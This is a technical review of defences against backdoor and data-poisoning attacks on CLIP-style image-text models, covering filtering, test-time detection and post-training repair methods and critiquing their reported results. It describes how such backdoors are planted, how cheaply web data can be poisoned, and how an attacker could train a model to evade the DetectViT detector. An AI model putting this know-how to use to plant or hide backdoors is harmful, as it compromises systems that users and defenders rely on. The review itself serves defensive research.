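The earliest defences of this kind exploit the mismatch between a poisoned image and its caption. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduced RoCLIP, which keeps a changing pool of random captions equal in size to 2% of the training set. In every third pass through the data, RoCLIP pairs each image with the pool caption whose vector is closest to the image's, instead of with its own caption. It usually pairs a clean photo of a dog with another caption about dogs. It should do the same with a triggered photo of a dog, because early in training the photo's vector is not yet close to captions about the target. RoCLIP also crops, flips, blurs and recolours the images at random and changes words in the captions.

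In a test on 1 million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions (CC3M), with a 16×16 patch on 150 images, RoCLIP lowered the attack success rate from 78% to 0%. A test on 100,000 pairs makes it hard to tell how much of that drop came from the caption pool. Random changes to images and captions alone lowered the success rate from 42.3% to 0.33%, and the pool alone lowered it to 0.67%.

Another weakness of RoCLIP is that two of every three passes still train on the original pairs. Yang and colleagues accepted this because they believed the attack works only if the model trains on poisoned pairs consistently. Later that year, the same three researchers reported nearly the opposite in *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023). According to that paper, a single pass over data with 0.01% poisoned pairs makes those pairs inseparable from clean ones, so a defence has to keep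 most of them out from the start.

Their second method, SafeCLIP, therefore sorts the pairs before normal training begins:

1. For five passes, SafeCLIP trains the image encoder on images alone and the text encoder on captions alone. Similar images move together, as do similar captions, but nothing yet pulls an image towards a false caption.
2. For one pass, it applies the usual CLIP loss at a hundredth of the normal learning rate. This links large groups of images and captions, such as dogs with "dog", while poisoned pairs stay far apart.
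3. It measures the similarity within each pair, fits two overlapping bell curves to the results and treats only pairs with very high similarity as safe.
4. It trains on the safe pairs with the CLIP loss and on the risky ones with the separate image and caption losses, and gradually enlarges the safe set.

Step 1 could go wrong if the image encoder groups triggered images by their shared patch. To prevent this, SafeCLIP matches each image to its nearest neighbour in a random pool instead of to an altered copy of itself. In the best case Yang and colleagues report, sorting left about four poisoned pairs per million in the safe set. According to their abstract, SafeCLIP lowers the success rate of various backdoor attacks from as much as 100% to 0%.

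### Looking for outliers

In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues look for triggered images by comparing each image with other training pairs instead of with its own caption. They first train a CLIP model normally on the suspect data, so that it learns any backdoor the data contains. They then draw random batches of 2,048 pairs and measure how isolated each image's vector is from the other image and caption vectors in its batch.

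The simplest measure is $d_k(q)$, the distance from image $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, with $k = 16$ by default. A rare but harmless kind of picture can also have distant neighbours, so a second measure, the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF), compares the image's distance with those of its neighbours:

$$
\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in NN_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}
$$

Here $NN_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of $q$. An image in a region of even density scores about 1. To take an example with invented numbers, if an image is 0.9 from its sixteenth-nearest neighbour, and each of its neighbours is 0.6 from its own sixteenth-nearest neighbour, the image scores 1.5. A third measure, dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), raises each ratio to the power of the estimated number of dimensions in which the data vary around that neighbour. In ten dimensions,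 a ball with 1.5 times the radius has about 58 times the volume, so a ratio of 1.5 can mean a very large difference in density.

Triggered images closely resemble one another, as Carlini and Terzis found, but they look isolated because they rarely share a batch. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 2,048 pairs contains an average of 0.2 poisoned pairs. A triggered image's sixteen nearest neighbours are therefore usually all clean images, and the trigger has moved it away from them.

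This explanation doesn't cover every result. Huang and colleagues measure detection by AUC, the probability that a random poisoned image gets a higher outlier score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. At a 10% poisoning rate, a batch holds about 205 poisoned pairs and SLOF's AUC falls to 63%, as expected if triggered images are each other's neighbours. Raising $k$ to 256 restores it to 99.99%. But at a 5% rate, with about 102 poisoned pairs per batch, the AUC is still 99.87% at $k = 16$. Triggered images must then also lie further from one another than clean images lie from their neighbours, which is hard to reconcile with the tight cluster that Huang and colleagues describe.

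For the patch attack at a 0.01% poisoning rate, SLOF reaches an AUC of 99.86% with a ResNet-50 as the image encoder. A threshold that catches 95% of the poisoned images also flags 0.25% of the clean ones. Results are worse with a ViT-B/16, even at a 0.1% poisoning rate. SLOF's AUC is then 96.42%, and catching 95% of the poisoned images means flagging 22.91% of the clean ones. Huang and colleagues suggest using a ResNet-50 to clean the data and then training any encoder on what remains.

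Clean-label attacks are harder to detect. The attacker pastes the patch only on images whose captions already mention the target, so every caption is true. With a ResNet-50, SLOF still reaches an AUC of 97.10%, but catching 95% of the poisoned images now means flagging 11.23% of the clean ones.

Scoring all of CC3M takes about 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors, or one GPU-hour. That excludes training the first model, which takes about 100 GPU-hours. The defender then has to train a second model on the cleaned data, so the method roughly doubles the compute needed for training unless the first model is much smaller than the final one.

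### How RoCLIP and SafeCLIP have fared

Huang and colleagues also compared full defences on CC3M. For their own, they removed the 10% of images with the highest DAO scores and trained a new model on the rest. They obtained these attack success rates, in percent, with a ResNet-50:

| Training | Patch | Patch, true captions | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.0 | 95.0 | 75.9 | 83.8 |
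| RoCLIP | 0.1 | 0.0 | 51.4 | 13.4 |
| SafeCLIP | 0.0 | 19.9 | 53.6 | 9.4 |
| Outlier removal, then ordinary CLIP | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Both older methods work against the plain patch, although RoCLIP loses a good deal of clean accuracy. SafeCLIP is weaker when the captions correctly describe the images, probably because it looks for image-caption pairs that don't match. On that attack, its sorting step has an AUC of 46.93%, slightly worse than random guessing.

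RoCLIP's result for the Blended attack is far worse than the 0.33% in its original paper. The original test was easier, since the attack succeeded only 28% of the time without a defence, compared with 75.9% here. In the retest, both older methods also failed completely against the attack that uses no trigger and targets one chosen image, although their own papers report stopping it in most or all cases. Huang and colleagues tried that attack on a single image, so the result could only be 0% or 100%.

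The team that developed the winning method ran the comparison, and no independent group appears to have repeated it. For the patch trigger, at least, the method's advantage over older ones is negligible, and removing 1% of the data is enough.

### The birthday cake in CC3M

The same outlier scores also flagged strange images in the original, unpoisoned CC3M. Some were placeholders for images that were no longer available, still paired with the missing pictures' captions. Others were near-copies of one picture of a birthday cake, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These near-copies appear 798 times, in about 0.03% of the data, three times the share an attacker needs to plant a patch backdoor.

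Huang and colleagues suspected that these images had accidentally created a backdoor. To test this, they searched for a pattern that makes any picture match the cake caption when pasted on it, penalizing patterns that covered much of the picture. They ran the search on their own model and on a ResNet-50 trained on a larger dataset, CC12M, and released by OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation of CLIP. The patterns they found had success rates of 92.38% and 98.92% on ImageNet photos.

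A search like this can also find a pattern that fools a clean model, so they repeated it on their own model with a great white shark as the target. The two resulting patterns succeeded only 45.37% and 13.09% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the cake search started from one of the cake images, while the shark searches started from random pixels. A picture of a cake should also match a caption about a cake to some extent, even without a backdoor. The result is good evidence that the models react unusually strongly to this image, but a shark search that started from a photo of a shark would have been a better control.

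The cake example also shows why filtering can be worthwhile even without an attacker. Web data often contains repeated or mismatched image-text pairs, and removing them discards little that the model could have used.

### What a filter leaves behind

The main objection to filtering is that the attack needs so few images. The version of CC3M that Huang and colleagues could still download has 2.3 million pairs, so a rate of 0.01% means 230 poisoned ones. A filter that catches 95% of them leaves about 12. That is probably too few for a patch trigger to work, since Carlini and Terzis found that even 75 had a weaker effect in large data sets. But an attacker who expects a filter can plant more. Huang and colleagues, citing earlier work on buying expired web domains, put the price of poisoning a web-scale data set at $10 for a rate of 0.01% and $10,000 for 0.1%. At the higher rate, the same filter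 would leave about 115 poisoned images in CC3M.

One test suggests that the few poisoned images a filter misses can be enough to keep a backdoor working. The test used three triggers (a patch, WaNet and a photo filter), each with a different target, at a total poisoning rate of 0.1%. Removing 10% of the data should have caught more than 95% of the poisoned images, yet the attack still succeeded 15% of the time, down from 74.7%. Adding separate image and caption losses with nearest neighbours, much as SafeCLIP does, reduced the success rate to 0.2%. Filtering and robust training complement each other, and a defender who is able to train the model twice has little reason to rely on only one.

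### Mending an image before classifying it

People who download a finished model have no training data to filter, and can only check images as they arrive. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) proposes CLIPGuard, a four-stage method that tries to cut the trigger out of the image and fill the hole.

CLIPGuard first records the image's vector $e_0$, then divides the image into a grid and masks one cell at a time. For each cell $i$, it measures how far the vector moves, $\Delta_i = \lVert e_i - e_0 \rVert_2$. These distances form a heat map that shows which regions the vector depends on most.

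In the second stage, a separate model called SAM (Segment Anything) outlines objects and shapes, but only where the heat map exceeds a threshold. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy estimate that this restriction cuts the segmentation work by 60–90%.

Next, CLIPGuard removes each outlined segment $s$, fills the gap to produce a new image $\hat{x}_s$, and computes

$$
\text{Score}(s) = \alpha\,\lVert f(\hat{x}_s) - e_0 \rVert_2 + \beta\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t \in T}\big(\text{Sim}(x,t) - \text{Sim}(\hat{x}_s,t)\big)
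$$

where $f$ is the image encoder, $T$ contains the $k$ text prompts that best match the original image $x$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. A segment gets a high score if removing it moves the vector a long way and lowers the similarity to the model's current top answers. For a triggered photo of a dog, removing the patch should do both, because the top answers include the target.

Finally, CLIPGuard fills in every segment that scores above a second threshold and submits the repaired image for classification. It uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for high-resolution images and a simpler method that copies nearby pixels for small ones. It also stores the vectors of removed triggers so that it can detect them in later images.

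Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested CLIPGuard on a CLIP ViT-B/16 that they had fine-tuned with 10% of the training images poisoned. They used STL-10, a set of small photos in ten categories, and Imagenette, ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet. For the two patch attacks most relevant here, they report these percentages:

| Data and attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, CLIPGuard | CA, no defence | CA, CLIPGuard |
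|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, BadNets patch | 98.18 | 2.90 | 91.13 | 86.34 |
| STL-10, BadCLIP | 98.23 | 3.34 | 88.60 | 81.67 |
| Imagenette, BadNets patch | 93.18 | 4.13 | 61.56 | 57.28 |
| Imagenette, BadCLIP | 98.80 | 2.13 | 58.60 | 55.34 |

The Imagenette accuracies, at about 60%, are surprisingly low for a CLIP model choosing among ten easy classes. The best CLIP model in 2021 reached 76.2% with a thousand classes. The tables label this data set "ImageNet", so the model may have had to choose among many more classes than the description of the test implies. Or the fine-tuning may have damaged the model.

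The high poisoning rate also makes the test easier in one respect. A model trained with the trigger on a tenth of its images probably reacts to it very strongly, and CLIPGuard looks for that reaction. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy varied the rate from 5% to 20% and found little difference, but even 5% is 500 times the 0.01% that is enough to plant a backdoor in web-scale training. A weaker backdoor might sometimes change the answer while moving the vector too little to cross the thresholds.

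A more basic problem is that the score does not distinguish a trigger from an object that matters. Suppose someone uses CLIP to find street photos that contain a stop sign. The sign is small, and removing it moves the vector and lowers the similarity to "a photo of a stop sign", so it scores highly for the same reasons a trigger does. Only the thresholds can keep CLIPGuard from removing it. If CLIPGuard fills in the sign, CLIP correctly classifies the mended picture as having none. The test images mostly show one large object, which remains easier to recognise after losing a segment than a distant sign would, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report no test with small objects. Clean accuracy drops by 3 to 7 points, which suggests that the method sometimes removes useful content even from these favourable images.

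The thresholds also weaken the claim that CLIPGuard needs no clean data. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy say the first threshold depends on the dataset, and a defender without clean images has no obvious way to set it. CLIPGuard does work without access to the model's weights, as long as the service running the model returns image vectors or similarities and not just a label.

Checking each image also takes time. With an 8×8 grid, CLIPGuard needs 0.16 seconds for an STL-10 image and 0.95 seconds for an Imagenette image on an RTX 4090 graphics card. At the Imagenette speed, checking a million images on one card would take 11 days. A 4×4 grid cuts the time on Imagenette to 0.54 seconds but raises the attack success rate from 3.14% to 10.87%.

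### Masking until the trigger fails

Rejecting a suspicious image is simpler than repairing it. *BackdoorIDS* relies on the sudden change in a triggered image's vector when a growing mask disables the trigger. To decide whether an image is triggered, it divides the image into 256 squares and masks them one by one in random order until three quarters are masked. It then groups the resulting vectors with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that puts points in the same group if a chain of short steps connects them.

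The longest permitted step is a multiple of the average distance among the first five vectors. In a triggered image, those five are almost identical, so the permitted step is tiny and the later jump splits the vectors into two groups. In a clean image, the vector drifts from the start, so the permitted step is larger and all the vectors usually form one group. The detector rejects any image whose vectors form more than one group.

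The tests used CLIP encoders and the BadCLIP attack, with triggers on 5% of the test images. The method caught 93.08% of triggered images with a ResNet-50 and 95.84% with a ViT-B/32. It also flagged 28.38% and 25.76% of the clean images, respectively, so roughly one harmless picture in four would be rejected. Dividing the image into 64 larger squares lowered the false alarm rate on the ViT to 6.67%, but the method then caught only 86.4% of triggered images. Each check takes about 0.2 seconds.

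The trigger in these tests was 32×32 pixels, four times the area of the standard patch. A smaller one could be harder to catch. On a 224×224 image, each masking square measures 14×14 pixels, so a 16×16 patch in the upper left corner has 77% of its area in a single square. Since masking stops after three quarters of the squares, that square stays unmasked in a quarter of cases. The trigger would then probably keep working throughout the masking, and the detector would register no jump.

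Image compression can also defeat the method. Detection on the ViT failed completely when the images had a JPEG quality below 40. An attacker who can choose the file format could exploit this if the trigger still works on the compressed image.

BDetCLIP, by Niu and colleagues (2024), varies the text instead of the image. As Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe it, the method compares an image with contrasting prompts and looks for an abnormal pattern of similarities. This avoids encoding hundreds of masked copies of the image, but it doesn't show where the trigger is, so the defender can reject the image but can't remove the trigger from it.

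### Comparing the attention heads

The cheapest test-time check reads the attention weights that a vision transformer computes anyway. *DetectViT* uses the two signs mentioned earlier, heads that all attend to one place and heads that differ unusually in how sharply they focus. For the first, let $\tilde a^{(\ell,h)}$ be the distribution of the CLS token's attention over the image tokens in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. The consistency score is the average cosine similarity between the distributions of two heads in the same layer, taken from the layer where it is highest:

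$$
S_{\text{cons}} = \max_{\ell}\ \frac{1}{\binom{H}{2}}\sum_{h<h'} \cos\big(\tilde a^{(\ell,h)},\, \tilde a^{(\ell,h')}\big)
$$

where $H$ is the number of heads per layer. The second score is the variance of attention entropy across the heads of a layer, again at its highest. To set the thresholds, the defender runs 64 or 128 presumably clean images through the model, takes the mean of each score and adds three standard deviations. An image that exceeds either threshold counts as triggered.

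On a CLIP ViT-B/32 with the BadCLIP attack, *DetectViT* reports catching every triggered image while flagging 0.17% of the clean ones. For this patch, the consistency score alone catches every triggered image and flags 0.02% of clean ones. Checking an image takes 0.016 seconds, most of which the model would need to process the image anyway. The method can work even if the attention pattern is a symptom of the backdoor rather than its cause.

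However, the false-alarm rate of 0.17% is the lowest among seven calibration collections, and was obtained with 128 images from iNaturalist, a collection of nature photos. With 128 images from any of the other six collections, the rate ranges from 2.65% to 8.52%. If the scores of clean images followed the same bell curve in every collection, the three-sigma rule would keep false alarms below about 0.15% for each score. The higher rates mean that photos of food or flowers produce different attention patterns from the ImageNet test images, and a defender may not know which collection resembles the images users will send.

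False alarms matter so much because triggered images are rare in normal use. Suppose that one image in a thousand carries a trigger. Among 100,000 images, the detectors would then raise these alarms, at the rates measured on the ViT-B/32:

| Detector | Triggered images caught, of 100 | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BackdoorIDS, 256 squares | 96 | 25,734 |
| BackdoorIDS, 64 squares | 86 | 6,663 |
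| DetectViT, iNaturalist calibration | 100 | 170 |
| DetectViT, Food101 calibration | 100 | 8,511 |

Only with the iNaturalist calibration could a person plausibly review every alarm.

An attacker who knows about DetectViT can train the model to keep DetectViT's scores low. When training penalised only the consistency score, the variance score rose and still identified every triggered image. When training penalised both, detection fell to 0.32%, but the attack's success rate also fell, from 99.99% to 14.93%. The DetectViT paper takes this as proof that hiding the attack's traces makes it ineffective. But an attacker may well prefer a backdoor that works about one time in seven and goes unnoticed to one that always works and always gets caught, since they can try again with another image.

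DetectViT also requires access to the attention weights, and so to the model itself. A defender with that much access can also change the model's weights to remove the backdoor, instead of leaving it in place and screening every image for its trigger.

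## The case for repairing the model after training

Most people who use a CLIP-style model can't inspect its training data and couldn't afford to train a replacement. OpenAI, for example, never released the training data for the original CLIP. But these users can change the weights, even if they have few images of their own. *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* gives the example of institutions that adapt CLIP to medical imaging or industrial inspection with a few labelled images per class.

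Repairing a model takes far fewer resources than retraining it. *Perturb and Recover* uses 250,000 clean image-text pairs, 1/1,600 of CLIP's training set, and estimates that repair takes between a hundredth and a thousandth of the resources needed to train from scratch.

Repairing the model with clean images is difficult because they don't contain the trigger. In a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights, the gradient for each weight is its input times the error at its output. If a feature responds only to the trigger, it is zero on every clean image, and the weights applied to it get no gradient. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, helps very little. *CleanerCLIP* (Xun, Liang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes for ten passes over 500,000 pairs in batches of 64, and at its learning rate an unused weight would shrink by only about 3.5%.

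Real networks use many of the same features for clean and triggered images, so fine-tuning on clean pairs disturbs a backdoor, though how much depends on the attack. In *GARD*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoored ViT-B/32 models on 500,000 clean pairs. The attack success rate fell from 99.92% to 44.09% for a BadNets patch, but only from 99.94% to 89.61% for BadCLIP. For BadEncoder, an attack that plants a 40×40 white patch in the image encoder alone, it fell from 99.38% to 0.12%. Since plain fine-tuning already defeats BadEncoder, success against it is little evidence that a more elaborate repair works better.

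### Fine-tuning with altered images and captions

CleanCLIP, the usual baseline, adds a loss within each modality to the ordinary contrastive loss $\mathcal{L}$. Let $u_j$ be the vector of image $j$, $w_j$ the vector of its caption, and $\tilde u_j$ and $\tilde w_j$ the vectors of altered copies. As *Perturb and Recover* sets it out, without the temperature, the objective is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{CleanCLIP}} = \mathcal{L} - \frac{\lambda}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(u_j\cdot\tilde u_j)}{\sum_{k}\exp(u_j\cdot\tilde u_k)} + \log\frac{\exp(w_j\cdot\tilde w_j)}{\sum_{k}\exp(w_j\cdot\tilde w_k)}\right]
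$$

with $\lambda = 1$. The first term in the brackets asks the model to pick out a photo's altered copy from those of all the photos in the batch, and the second does the same for captions. Since neither term compares images with text, each encoder has to organise its inputs by their own content, which should weaken false links between the two. The image changes come from AutoAugment, a collection of strong distortions, and the caption changes from EDA, which swaps, drops or replaces words.

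CleanCLIP often works against a plain patch but usually fails against BadCLIP. Xun and colleagues' explanation is that ordinary attacks gather triggered images in a new cluster, which CleanCLIP can break up. BadCLIP, they argue, moves triggered images into the region that real images of the target already occupy, so there is no separate cluster to break up.

Two other teams plotted BadCLIP's image vectors and saw something different. Sun and colleagues found that the triggered images formed a distinct cluster and didn't move closer to real photos of the target. *Neural Antidote* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also found a clear gap between the two groups. All of these plots flatten hundreds of dimensions into two, which can distort distances, so they don't settle whether triggered images move closer to the target's photos. Sun and colleagues' similarity scores are firmer evidence that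 triggered images match the target's *text* very strongly, which they can do without resembling its photos.

CleanerCLIP adds altered captions to CleanCLIP. In each pass through the data, Xun and colleagues pick a few thousand captions at random and make two versions of each. One keeps the subject, verb and object, so "a black dog happily chases a red ball in the park" might become "black dog chases red ball". The other changes the adjectives, verb or nouns, as in "black dog carries red ball". The replacement words come from lists of 3,000 terms compiled with ChatGPT and WordNet, a lexical database. An extra contrastive loss pulls the image towards the accurate short caption and away from the false ones.

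The backdoor depends on a match between the vector of an image containing the trigger and the vector of the target caption, so changing either vector can break it. This is why training on altered captions can work against an image trigger. Training the text encoder to separate captions that differ by a single word changes its vectors, and the target caption's vector may then no longer match those of images containing the trigger.

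With a ResNet-50 as the image encoder, CleanCLIP lowered BadCLIP's success rate from 99.27% to 69.87%, and CleanerCLIP lowered it to 17.85%. Against the BadNets patch, the success rates after repair were 1.88% and 0.45%, respectively. The test favoured the defender in two ways. Xun and colleagues altered 1,000 captions per pass for most attacks and 3,000 for BadCLIP, although a real defender wouldn't know which attack to expect. They also fine-tuned on the same 500,000 pairs used to build the attacks, presumably with the true captions restored, so the repair could correct what the model had learned from the poisoned photos.

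### Pushing both encoders away from their old state

*Perturb and Recover* introduces PAR, which needs neither strong distortions nor altered captions. It assumes that a model moved far enough from its poisoned state will forget the backdoor. For a batch of $N$ clean images $x_j$, it measures how far the image encoder $f$ has moved from the poisoned encoder $f_P$:

$$
S_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert f(x_j) - f_P(x_j)\rVert_2^2 = 2 - \frac{2}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos\big(f(x_j), f_P(x_j)\big)
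$$

A matching term $S_{\text{text}}$ covers the text encoder. The full loss is the contrastive loss minus the average of the two distances, and each distance counts only while it is at most $\tau$:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}} = \mathcal{L} - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{1}[S_{\text{image}}\le\tau]\,S_{\text{image}} + \mathbb{1}[S_{\text{text}}\le\tau]\,S_{\text{text}}\Big)
$$

The default threshold of 2.15 corresponds to an average cosine of −0.075, which requires the repaired encoder to give each clean image a vector roughly at right angles to its old one. The model can still work after such a large change because both encoders change, and the contrastive loss depends only on how image and text vectors compare with each other.

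That freedom also leaves a loophole, because the formula allows training to rotate all image and text vectors in the same way. Both distances could then exceed the threshold while every similarity stayed the same, including the one between the trigger and the target. Changing two matrices would be enough, since each of CLIP's encoders ends in a linear map.

In practice, training seems to follow a more complicated path than a pure rotation, which wouldn't raise the contrastive loss. The loss rises quickly at first, then falls once the encoders reach the threshold. The model gets worse at matching images with captions, then relearns how to match them from clean pairs alone. To move the model far enough, PAR starts with a high learning rate and reduces it over ten passes.

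In the paper's own tests on a ViT-B/32, PAR lowered the success rate of a random-noise patch from 89.9% to 0.1%, compared with 6.4% for CleanCLIP. PAR's advantage almost disappears on the harder BadCLIP attack, where the success rate was 18.2% after PAR and 19.6% after CleanCLIP. PAR can also use synthetic data. Against a striped patch, the success rate was 15.9% when PAR used 250,000 pairs made with an image generator, and 50.1% when it used the same number of real pairs. The synthetic pairs reduced ImageNet accuracy somewhat, but a defender who generates the images avoids the risk that someone else has poisoned them.

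### Reconstructing the trigger

PAR disturbs the whole model because it has no idea where the backdoor is. InverTune, by Sun and colleagues, tries to find out first.

It starts by looking for the target. InverTune computes a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that makes the model misclassify most images it is applied to. In a backdoored model, the easiest way to change many answers at once should be the route that the attacker has already built. InverTune therefore compares how often the model predicts each class with and without the pattern, and picks the class with the largest increase:

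$$
y_t = \arg\max_{y}\big(P_{\text{adv}}(y) - P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big)
$$

In a ten-class example using the BadCLIP attack, images with the universal pattern had similarity scores of about 21 to 22 with the target class's text. Those from the other nine classes scored only 5 to 11 with the text for their own class. When Wang and colleagues ran this step on a BadCLIP model whose target was "banana", the model classified 76.34% of the altered images as bananas.

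Sun and colleagues also offer a proof that the universal pattern must lead to the target. Its main assumption, that moving an image towards the target is the most efficient way to change the model's answer, is most of what they need to prove. A more practical problem is the search, which covers only a fixed list of classes. Sun and colleagues point out that a defender can't list every possible target, since CLIP accepts any text. Yet if the attacker chose a caption about a particular person or product, a search over ImageNet's thousand classes could at best find a related class. The formula also returns a class even if the model has no backdoor.

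Next, InverTune reconstructs a trigger for that target. It represents the trigger as a pattern $t$ and a mask $m$, whose values determine how much of the pattern replaces each pixel, so an altered image is $\tilde x = m \odot t + (1-m)\odot x$. It then adjusts both to minimise

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = 5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{emb}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + 0.01\,\lVert m\rVert_1
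$$

The first term falls when the altered image matches the target's text. The second keeps the altered image's vector close to the original image's vector, and the third keeps the two images visually similar. The last term favours a small mask, which suits a patch. The first two terms partly oppose each other, so the search favours triggers that change the model's answer while moving the image's vector as little as possible.

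The final step tunes only the neurons that respond to the reconstructed trigger. InverTune measures how much each layer's average activation changes when the trigger appears, and selects the layers where this change is more than one standard deviation above the mean. Within those layers, a clustering algorithm separates the neurons that change a lot from those that change little. One loss then trains the neurons that change a lot to respond to triggered images as they do to clean ones, while a second preserves the similarities between clean images and their captions. This tuning takes 200 steps and a single batch of 64 images, although the earlier searches use 50,000.

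On a ResNet-50, Sun and colleagues report that the attack success rate fell from 87.73% to 0.02% for BadNets and from 98.36% to 0.49% for BadCLIP. In Wang and colleagues' timing test, the whole process took 93 minutes on one graphics card. The universal pattern took 74 of those minutes, and tuning the neurons took just over one.

### Comparing CLIP with a segmentation model

In *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025) look for the backdoor with the help of a second model that doesn't have it. They use FastSAM, a faster version of the SAM model in CLIPGuard, and prompt it with a list of object names.

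For each image, the poisoned CLIP produces a list $L$ of the objects it thinks are present. In one of the paper's examples, a patched photo of a boat yields "umbrella", "boat", "ocean", "river" and "water", where "umbrella" is the attacker's target. The segmentation model searches for each of these and returns a list $S$ of those it finds, along with their regions. CLIP then labels each region separately, which gives a third list $R$. The suspicious labels are those in $L$ that appear in neither of the other two:

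$$
P = (L \setminus S)\setminus R
$$

In this example, that leaves "umbrella". The paper calls the result a list of triggers, but the list contains labels, so the method finds the target label without reconstructing the patch. Removing everything in $R$ can also remove the true target. If the patch lies on the boat, the cropped region contains the patch, so CLIP will probably label that region "umbrella" too, and "umbrella" will drop off the list. Detection did work best with the patch in the bottom right corner, where it is less likely to cover an object.

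A second algorithm lists the labels that the attack affects, so that the defender can include more images of them in the fine-tuning data. As printed, it lists them only when a known suspicious label appears in both $S$ and $R$. But a label becomes suspicious by being absent from both, so this condition would hold mainly for photos that contain a real umbrella. The code may well use a more sensible condition.

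The method identified the trigger in 87.4% to 90.1% of test images, all of which contained the patch. Someone who has just downloaded a model has no such images. On ordinary photos, the two models' outputs would also differ whenever CLIP predicted something plausible that wasn't there, and Hossain and colleagues don't report how often that would cause a false alarm.

The repair applies CleanCLIP to a selected data set. For the model trained on 400 million pairs, it lowered the attack's success rate from 94.60% to 13.87%, while CleanCLIP without the selected data lowered it to 17.00%. For a model trained on CC3M alone, the rates after repair were 9.70% with the selected data and 10.60% without it. So most of the improvement comes from CleanCLIP's loss, and the search contributes about one to three percentage points.

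### Searching for whatever moves the image vector

GARD also searches for weaknesses. It looks for changes that move a clean image's vector as far as possible, then trains the model not to react to them. It doesn't try to identify the target or reconstruct the trigger. The defender needs the backdoored model and a set of clean images with captions. In the main tests, Wang and colleagues used 20 images from each ImageNet class, 20,000 in all, with captions such as "a photo of a mushroom".

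The first search changes the whole image slightly. With $f(x)$ as the image's vector, it seeks

$$
\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\Big[1 - \cos\big(f(x+\delta), f(x)\big)\Big]
$$

where $\epsilon = 8/255$ is the most that any colour value may change. The search takes six steps. Each one computes how the distance would change with every pixel, then raises or lowers each colour value by 1/255 in the direction that increases the distance. It can't start from the unaltered image, because at $\delta = 0$ the two vectors coincide and the gradient is zero, so it needs a small random change to begin with.

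The second search replaces a 32×32 square in the centre of the image with a patch $p$. It maximises the same distance, also in six steps, but the patch may take any colours:

$$
p^* = \arg\max_{p}\Big[1 - \cos\big(f(\text{image with } p), f(x)\big)\Big]
$$

GARD then updates the model with a loss that has three parts:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{GARD}} = \mathcal{L} + 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_g + 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_p, \qquad \mathcal{L}_q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[1 - \cos\big(f(x_j^q),\, \text{sg}[f(x_j)]\big)\Big]
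$$

Here $x_j^g$ is image $j$ with the whole-image change and $x_j^p$ is the same image with the patch. The contrastive loss $\mathcal{L}$ on clean pairs keeps the model useful. Without it, an encoder could bring both other terms to zero by mapping every image to the same vector. The stop-gradient operator, sg, treats the clean image's vector as a constant, so the model can lower those terms only by moving the altered image's vector back towards the clean one. Without sg, it could also move the clean vector towards the altered one, along the direction the search has just found, which may lead to the attacker's target.

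GARD repeats the searches throughout training because each update changes which patterns are most disruptive. Ten passes took 42.5 minutes on one graphics card, while CleanCLIP took 215 minutes on 25 times as much data.

The method resembles adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small, deliberately harmful changes. Wang and colleagues tested a standard version that used the same 20,000 images but only whole-image changes. On a ResNet-50, BadNets still succeeded 54.03% of the time and BadCLIP 76.58% after this training, compared with 0.11% and 0.03% after GARD. Training against faint changes across the whole image evidently doesn't protect against a small, strong patch.

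### What a patch in the centre reveals about a trigger in the corner

GARD pastes its patch in the centre, but an attacker may put a smaller one in a corner. Before building the defence, Wang and colleagues tested whether this mismatch matters. They used 256 ImageNet photos and two backdoored ViT-B/32 encoders, both with "mushroom" as the target. One had the BadCLIP backdoor, with a 16×16 trigger in the bottom right corner, and the other had BadVision, whose trigger covers the whole image. They ran both searches on every photo and measured how much each search raised the probability of "mushroom" above its value for a random starting pattern.

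| Backdoor | Search | Rise in "mushroom", percentage points | Rank among 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 32×32 patch in the centre | 3.43 | 1 |
| BadCLIP | whole image | 0.11 | 147 |
| BadVision | 32×32 patch in the centre | 0.03 | 218 |
| BadVision | whole image | 30.61 | 1 |

The central patch raised the score of BadCLIP's target class more than that of any other class, even though the patch had the wrong size and position and the search for it never used the target. A likely reason is that a vision transformer applies the same weights to every image token, so a weakness at one position probably exists to a lesser degree at others.

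The effect is small in absolute terms. The patch raised the rate of "mushroom" answers by only 3.43 points, while the real trigger produced that answer almost every time. Wang and colleagues don't report the same test on a clean model, which would show whether adversarial patches tend to produce "mushroom" even without a backdoor. The BadVision encoder partly fills this gap, since the same kind of patch hardly raised the rate there. Still, two encoders with a single target are limited evidence for a general rule.

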